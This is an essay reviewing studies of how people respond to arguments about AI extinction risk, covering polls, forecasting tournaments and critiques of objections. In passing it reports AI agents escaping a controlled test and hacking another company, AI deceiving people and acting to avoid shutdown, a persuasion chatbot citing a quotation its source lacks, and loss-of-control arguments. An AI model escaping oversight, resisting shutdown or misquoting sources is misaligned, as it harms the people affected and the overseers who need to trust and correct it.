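A popular explanation for the failure of warnings about AI is that people can't bear to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of extinction. Their main support is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people would be terrified by the knowledge that they will die if nothing protected them from it. Their self-esteem protects them,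 and so does a shared view of the world, such as a religion or nationalism, which lets them feel part of something that will outlast them.

The theory predicts that a reminder of death will make people defend that view more fiercely. In a 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or something harmless, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a moderate effect on average. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates an average like this.

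Many Labs 4, a project led by the psychologist Richard Klein, repeated the 1994 experiment at many laboratories. To test whether expert advice helps, some laboratories followed advice from the theory's founders and others worked out their own procedure from published descriptions. The effect didn't appear in either group, so the project couldn't answer that question. The published analysis covers 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. The Norwegian psychologists Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also found no effect in two experiments of their own.

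Pyszczynski, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger replied to an early version of the Many Labs results. They pointed out that the project's plan had called for at least 40 participants in each condition, but the analysis included laboratories that fell short. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect at the ones that had followed the founders' advice. Their complaint about procedure was fair, but Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many different rules about whom to include, and most of their analyses favoured no effect. Their largest overall estimate was 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen student who had written about death would show a stronger patriotic reaction than one from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

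Defenders of the theory can also argue that an essay criticising America may no longer offend American students as it did in the early 1990s. That could be true, and one experiment can't refute a whole theory. But the effect would then depend on the decade and the essay, so it would be far from a universal barrier to hearing about extinction.

The experiment measures how students judge an essayist after a reminder of death, which isn't direct evidence of whether they would listen to a warning that could save their lives. Research on frightening health messages is more relevant. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages generally change attitudes and behaviour, especially when they tell people what they can do about the danger.

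Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, raised public concern even though it showed mass death. They explain that viewers could connect it with Hiroshima and with memories of the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover resembles nothing that anybody has lived through. This may well be right, but if so, the obstacle is unfamiliarity, and the fear of death explains little. Messages about extinction also moved people least in their own test of different warnings, but the test doesn't show why.

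Mortality avoidance is therefore a weak explanation. Some people surely do change the subject when extinction comes up. But most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll said they were concerned about human survival, which would be surprising if the public couldn't face the thought. Even a strong tendency to avoid the subject wouldn't explain why people who do listen to the arguments so often misunderstand them.

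## What happens when people are given arguments for AI risk?

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity with little power. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

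In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Estimates averaged about 24%, and the arguments raised the average by only 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this wide would appear in about one poll in 15. Some of the changes came from the way people answered. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice.

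### The argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked lower at raising their estimates, but still did better than two of the real arguments.

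This is the most important result in the poll because it affects how to read all the others. People who call an argument compelling may be responding to its reasoning, but they may also be polite, impressed by confident prose, or guessing what the researchers want to hear. The music text serves as a placebo because it leaves out the reasoning and keeps everything else. Without it, nobody could tell how much of the response was due to the reasoning. Suppose that 20 people in 100 raise their estimate after reading about instrumental convergence. If 18 in 100 do the same after reading about music, the reasoning accounts for about two of the 20. If five do, it accounts for about 15.

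A participant could sensibly have found the claim compelling as a claim about music, since AI probably will change how people make music. But that participant would have judged whether the claim is true without considering whether it supports the conclusion. The poll did ask people whether they understood what they had read, which is more than most studies have done, but someone who mistook the music text for an argument about extinction could honestly have answered yes.

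The rankings themselves are shaky. Each argument had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". It would be easy to repeat on a larger scale, yet researchers seldom include a placebo. (An exception is Field, whose reading experiment with AI experts included a news article about AI that avoided existential risk.)

### When readers see the other side

In the first of the four polls, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had included counterarguments under each argument. When it removed them in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

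People who believe the case for AI risk may find it alarming that a few lines of objection could reverse its effect, while sceptics may answer that the objections were good ones. The poll doesn't settle which view is right, but it does show that persuading readers can conflict with helping them understand. A person who understands the argument can state a strong objection to it, so the version without objections was the less complete explanation, even though it did more to raise estimates. One reader of the results proposed printing a reply to each counterargument, which would at least show whether people were weighing the objections or just reacting to their presence.

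The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. As another reader pointed out, this is probably because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while the average participant had started at 24%. People who learn that experts consider a danger less likely than they do can reasonably lower their own estimates.

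### An hour at Harvard

A live event produced a much more lopsided change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better able to interpret human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

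*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the opinions of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table groups them by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

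| Had heard about it before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the changed estimates and greater confidence together as a sign of greater clarity. They may be right, but people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt they had learned a lot from false claims too.

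The newcomers ended up with higher estimates than the experts, though before the event, how much people had heard made no significant difference to their estimates. If the newcomers had only learned what the experts already knew, the two groups should have stayed roughly level. The experts may have met the same arguments years ago and discounted them for reasons a newcomer wouldn't have time to find in an hour. The difference may also mean nothing, since there were only ten experts, they had classed themselves as experts, and only two of them changed their estimates.

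The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a very blunt title, and its median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. About 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who completed both. There was no control group, but being asked twice probably doesn't explain the result, because people who changed their estimates in the AI Impacts poll split almost evenly between raising and lowering them. Social pressure might explain it. The survey was anonymous, but everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker, who was one of the two authors, hoped for. No one surveyed the audience again a month later.

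The questions covered probability, confidence and priorities, but not whether anybody had understood the argument.

### Articles, videos and headlines

Before-and-after surveys of online audiences have the same weakness. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on the subject, showed articles or videos about AI and extinction to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles. On average, 40% of participants also moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction, or added it to the list. The study counted a rise on this second measure as increased awareness and everything else as no effect, so the measure could not show whether a video had made some viewers take the danger less seriously. The study had no control group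 either, and it did not test participants again later. A person who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is very likely to mention AI when asked what might cause extinction.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts. He didn't measure their concern beforehand, but asked afterwards how the text had affected it. About 79% said their concern had increased. Asking people this can lead them to say they were affected, and they have to remember how worried they were three minutes earlier. Wilson calls the finding definitive and cites a moderate effect size, but that statistic measures how much responses to the four texts differed from one another, and chance could easily account for the differences. His impression that sceptics mostly don't understand the risks comes from his conversations, and the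 survey didn't test it.

Studies with a comparison group have found smaller changes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with short opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

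The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing prejudice. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline result, but the difference disappeared in the third. Participants thought present harms much more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. This is good evidence about how reading affects people's views over a few minutes. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it leaves open whether the topic draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, which is probably what the critics mind most.

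Headlines are too short to explain a danger, so Hoes and Gilardi mostly measured the effect of announcing one. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring what an explanation adds. In it, 200 Americans read one-sentence definitions of 16 worries about AI, while another 203 read the same definitions followed by full descriptions with examples. The description of superintelligence included a short version of the instrumental convergence argument, about an AI told to make as much money as possible. Across all 16 worries, concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group that read the longer texts, a difference that could be due to chance.

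If that is right, explaining the reasons hardly changes how worried people say they are. But the figure pools superintelligence with 15 other subjects, including plagiarism and AI romance, and a study of this size could have missed a modest effect. Sixteen descriptions in a row are also a lot to read carefully. And a reader might have understood the paragraph about superintelligence for the first time but found it no more worrying than the definition, in which case the results would not show the new understanding.

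Telling people that the danger is close doesn't seem to alarm them much either. In a March 2024 survey experiment by Menon and Zhang, people who read that human-level AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed about automation than people who read that it was far off, according to the University of California, Merced. The study was about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about how people see the risk of extinction.

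Longer reading can change opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read either neutral articles about AI, in more or less humanlike language, or excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophe. They asked participants, for example, whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. The warnings had a substantial effect on people's views, while the humanlike wording made little or no difference.

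Hou and colleagues also gave readers a short comprehension test after each article, which makes theirs the only one of these studies of the public to check what people had taken in. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 of 900 people. The change in opinion therefore occurred among people who had read the warnings properly, although a test like this shows only that they remembered what the articles said.

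Before and after reading, participants wrote a description of a person talking to a chatbot. Those who had read the warnings also described the chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. This hints that a text can make readers more worried while pushing them towards the idea that a dangerous AI must be a kind of person. But the language needn't reflect a mistake, since people say that a car refuses to start without believing that it has a will.

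### Extinction as a campaign message

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three messages each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A theme's score reflects how often respondents picked its messages as most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest.

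Scores like this only compare the themes with each other. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives or none would have. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. The scores depend on the choice of messages too. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average. Existential risk might have done better with three different messages.

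The test also favours dangers that need no explanation. Most people can see at once why losing their job would be bad, whereas the loss-of-control argument takes five steps, so a one-line message can give its conclusion but hardly any of its reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues have good grounds for telling campaigners not to put extinction on a placard, but much weaker grounds for the view that the reasoning itself fails with most people, because they didn't show anybody the reasoning.

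However, other results support the same conclusion. In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control rather than dangerous new agents. Of Wilson's four texts, the one on instrumental convergence raised concern least, and a story about gradually losing control raised it most. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 worries in the study by Travis M. Each ranking is weak evidence by itself, but together they suggest that the argument about agents with the wrong goals is the least persuasive part of the case for AI risk. People may find the argument hard to follow, or they may understand it and think it weak.

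Arguments for AI risk seem to be more convincing when they include a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans reacted to a script about AI's dangers and possible regulations. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the firm had replaced the warnings with an account of a recent attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test and more than 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Most people in the focus groups hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as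 far-fetched.

The August script also differed in other ways, and different groups heard it, so the incident may not be the only reason for the different response. It's also unclear what people learned from the incident. The new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They might have concluded that the films were right, or that an AI can do harm while pursuing a task somebody gave it, which is roughly the point of the loss-of-control argument.

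In July, Engagious also found that participants supported all six regulations it proposed, including a "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Support for a policy therefore doesn't reliably show that someone even accepts the argument for it.

### Chatbots and personal stories

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that asks users why they doubt that AI would kill everyone and then answers their objections. This should suit a difficult argument better than a headline does, because people can raise the objection that actually bothers them. The evidence that it works consists of ratings from users who chose to leave one. The chatbot's makers concede that these users may be unusual and that some gave it zero because they already agreed. They also distrust the favourable ratings from AI safety researchers, who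 presumably did not need persuading. One critic found that the chatbot had cited a 69% figure and a quotation that did not appear in the paper it named. The makers replied that this was rare and that most conversations were about the arguments themselves.

Researchers can test dialogue in randomised trials. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports one in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. There is no comparable evidence that the chatbot arguing for AI risk changes people's beliefs.

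The best recent trial of a related method, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), dealt with dangers other than AI. Americans wrote a story about their own lives with an AI system that suggested what might happen next. In one experiment, the story imagined that cuts to science funding had left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, it imagined that a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same issue. Others used the writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. This last group served as a placebo to control for the novelty of writing with an AI.

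The method reliably made the danger feel closer than the placebo did, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. For science funding, a randomly chosen participant who had written about the long wait would feel closer to the issue than one from the placebo group about 71% of the time. But support for science funding rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, which chance could explain, while support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67. People who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their views on it.

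Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI catastrophe fails to engage people because they can't relate it to their own lives. This trial suggests that a personal story could help them relate to it without changing their opinions about policy. It also suggests that such stories could mislead people, because the AI system supplied most of the concrete detail, and a vivid account of a person's own day after an AI takeover would feel just as close even if the takeover were impossible.

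### What the studies measured

The table lists the studies about catastrophic AI risk and the outcomes each one recorded. "Estimate" means a judgement of how likely a catastrophe is. None of the researchers asked people to explain the argument in their own words, work out what it implies for an unfamiliar system or state the best objection to it. The 65% whose answers didn't change in the AI Impacts poll could therefore include both people who didn't understand the argument and people who understood it but found it unconvincing.

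| Study | Estimate | Concern | Policy support | Self-rated understanding | Tested understanding | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | No | Only whether the risk should be a priority | No | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, on a rating scale | Ratings of capability and impact | Yes, in one experiment | No | No | No |
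| Hou and colleagues | No | Agreement with worries about losing control | No | No | Reading check only | No |
| Travis M. | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wilson | No | Self-reported change | Self-reported change | No | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No, only which message would spur action | No | No | No |
| Engagious | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

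## Do doubters misunderstand the arguments or have good reasons to reject them?

Dennis thinks a computer does only what somebody programmed it to do, and Owen is an informed sceptic, but both would tell a pollster that AI won't end humanity. Wilson's conversations led him to believe that most sceptics are like Dennis, though most sceptics would presumably say they are like Owen.

| | If doubters mostly misunderstand | If doubters mostly have reasons |
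|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Doubters know less about the argument than worried people do | Well-informed people take both sides |
| Long discussion | Opinions move closer as understanding improves | Opinions stay apart, though each side can state the other's case |
| Objections | They attack things the argument doesn't claim | They attack one of its actual claims |

Doubters may misunderstand the arguments, have good reasons to reject them, or both. For example, the same person might be confused about how AI systems are trained but make a good point about politics.

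### What AI experts have heard of

The best evidence for misunderstanding comes from people who work on AI. Field asked 111 of them how well they knew various technical terms, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among academics the figure was 70%. A third of the whole group knew equally little about the alignment problem, which is the general problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

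Opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms. For example, 41% of people who knew little about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

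Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. This may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risk is overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Scepticism could also cause the lack of knowledge, because people who find the argument silly when they first hear it are unlikely to read the literature.

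The sample makes this worse because only about one in ten invitees replied, and about 9% of those who did were safety researchers, mostly from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. These researchers know the vocabulary and are worried, so even a few of them could produce much of the correlation. A correlation among the academics alone would be stronger evidence.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so some people who didn't recognise "instrumental convergence" must have believed something close to it. And 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training examples, though many of them presumably do this in their jobs.

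The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself. A sceptic could therefore apply Field's reasoning about sceptics to them, and argue that worry comes from ignorance of the engineering. Anyone who finds that argument too quick has the same reason to doubt Field's.

Field then randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on misaligned AI, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article from *Wired* that didn't mention existential risk. If experts doubt the danger because they haven't heard the arguments, the warnings should have changed more minds than the news article did. Concern rose slightly overall, but no reading had a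 clear effect.

Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes with an excerpt is also unlikely to correct a misconception, since whole biology courses often fail to. But some comments show that people understood the text and found fault with it. One person complained that the reading extrapolated from a graph, and explaining the graph again won't remove that doubt, because the person's objection was that the same reasoning would eventually make transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics.

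### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

Field's experts rated their own knowledge, whereas Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested what 2,000 American adults knew by asking whether AI could already do each of 16 things, such as recommending films or feeling genuine emotions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the survey.

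Of the 24% who got at least 12 right, 71% thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be built, or should be built only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Of the 15% who got seven or fewer right, 45% thought so. But among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, which is closer to the share of low scorers who did (39%) than to the share of high scorers.

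This is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that doubters are ill-informed and overconfident. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone who already feared AI had an advantage on those two questions. High scorers were also older, richer and better educated on the whole, and any of these differences might affect their opinions.

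Low scorers were also less likely than high scorers to call curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI (68% compared with 91%), and less likely to call possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI (48% compared with 79%). Some low scorers probably rushed or chose "not sure" throughout. Other answers look careless as well. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so a few must have supported both.

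The test also covered what AI can do rather than why it might be dangerous. A person could get all 16 answers right without knowing why a system would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Eight weeks of discussion

Researchers can test whether informed people still disagree by first giving them time to discuss the arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and were given incentives to share their best arguments. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither side changed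 the other's views much.

Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't had a fair chance to absorb the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had hardly encountered it before and also had a dozen other subjects to discuss. By then the institute had run a second project, in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

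The sceptics read a long series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median forecasts. "Existential catastrophe" means extinction, or a collapse that lasts a million years.

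| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
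| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups remained far apart. Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the best three arguments on each side, and each group's summaries of the other side largely matched the arguments that side had made. One sceptic wrote that fellow sceptics had offered "no convincing argument" against worrying about instrumental convergence. However, the researchers judged the match themselves, and a few participants still felt misunderstood by the other group. A good summary also shows only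 that someone can explain an argument and its main objections, not that they could apply it to a new case. Still, no other study of AI risk has given doubters nearly as much time with the argument.

These sceptics were not typical doubters, though, because the institute chose them partly for the high-quality explanations they had written of their forecasts in the tournament. They show that people like Owen exist, but we can't use them to estimate how common such people are relative to people like Dennis.

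Nearly everyone expected powerful AI this century, so the sceptics weren't rejecting the idea that AI could surpass people. But they still expected AI to take much longer to far surpass human abilities, thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and trusted society to respond. They also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

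The sceptics said what would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. Asking the same people again would be worthwhile now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company.

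Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament may have changed so few minds because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, with no risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. If this is right, even well-informed people on either side may have bad reasons for their views.

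But failing to agree isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who worked on joint projects with their opponents, about 34% said somebody's beliefs shifted, 24% said nobody's did, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Some of the gap may also come from how people turn ignorance into a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one face and perhaps on three others. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every face that could have one would put it at 4/6, even though both know the same things about the die. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried person who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out could disagree about AI in much the same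 way.

### How the forecasters did

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

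This counts against the sceptics' expectation that the world changes slowly, at least for AI. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw. The experts were also more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid progress from technology in general.

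The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who warned that superintelligence was imminent. A person can fully understand the loss-of-control argument and still expect it to matter much later than those executives do. That disagreement is about timing, and a better explanation of the argument probably can't resolve it the way new results can.

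### Disagreements about causes

To find the source of the dispute, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to analyse the views on AI that guests expressed on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to March 2026. They sorted each guest's reasons into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where each pair's reasoning first diverged.

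On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. Current facts made up 39% of the guests' reasons but only 19% of their root disagreements, so the two sides mostly accept the same facts about today's AI but disagree about what will follow from them.

One pair was the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually, that people will develop countermeasures as they have for other technologies, and that everyone will have an AI assistant to block manipulative AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. In his view, a company can recover from being hacked, but humanity could not recover if this software failed. Both men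 regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

This looks like reasoned disagreement, but the method can't distinguish it from misunderstanding. Misconceptions are often mistaken beliefs about causes, so they would show up in the same 40%. The optimists often argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it instead of letting it evolve. A guest who says this may have thought hard about instrumental convergence and rejected it, or may believe that engineers program an AI's goals line by line. Koçak and colleagues also had the models assume that each speaker was making sense and fill in unstated reasons. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such addition, which could make a confused guest look more coherent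 than they were.

### Three objections, premise by premise

Critics of the case for AI risk often argue in interviews and opinion pieces, which leave little room to spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of these arguments and reply to them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They don't claim that their reconstructions capture any one critic's exact view. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

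The distraction argument has two premises.

1. Talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems.
2. If it does these things, it distracts people from the harm that AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the first premise, saying that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries. They also point to California, where the governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They dispute the second premise by saying that attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are also mostly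 reassuring about distraction. This evidence doesn't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The distraction argument doesn't contradict any of the five claims in the loss-of-control argument. It also seems to assume that the danger is small. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper *El País* that the danger is "very unlikely and speculative", and that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". If she is right, the complaint about distraction is a strong one, but if she is wrong, people ought to pay attention to the danger even if other causes get less attention as a result.

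The argument from human frailty goes like this.

1. AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation.
2. We can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So we needn't spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

Swoboda and colleagues think the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Several teams might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. A defender can call careless combination a human failing too, but if every mistake counts, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to fix. Swoboda and colleagues also object to the last step, because we may have to study how a takeover could happen to learn which failings matter most. Their reply seems right, but the argument is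 still a useful corrective for somebody like Gail, because no AI becomes dangerous without people making decisions along the way.

The argument from checkpoints is the most serious of the three, because it challenges the claim that a capable AI could escape correction.

1. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, it would have to pass several checkpoints. Somebody would have to build it. People would have to give up control of the energy and chips it runs on. The economy would have to work without human labour. The system would need access to terrible weapons, and nobody could have switched it off.
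2. People can intervene at each checkpoint.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve us, because we are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". On their argument, killing us would be suicidal for an AI until machines can run the mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves.

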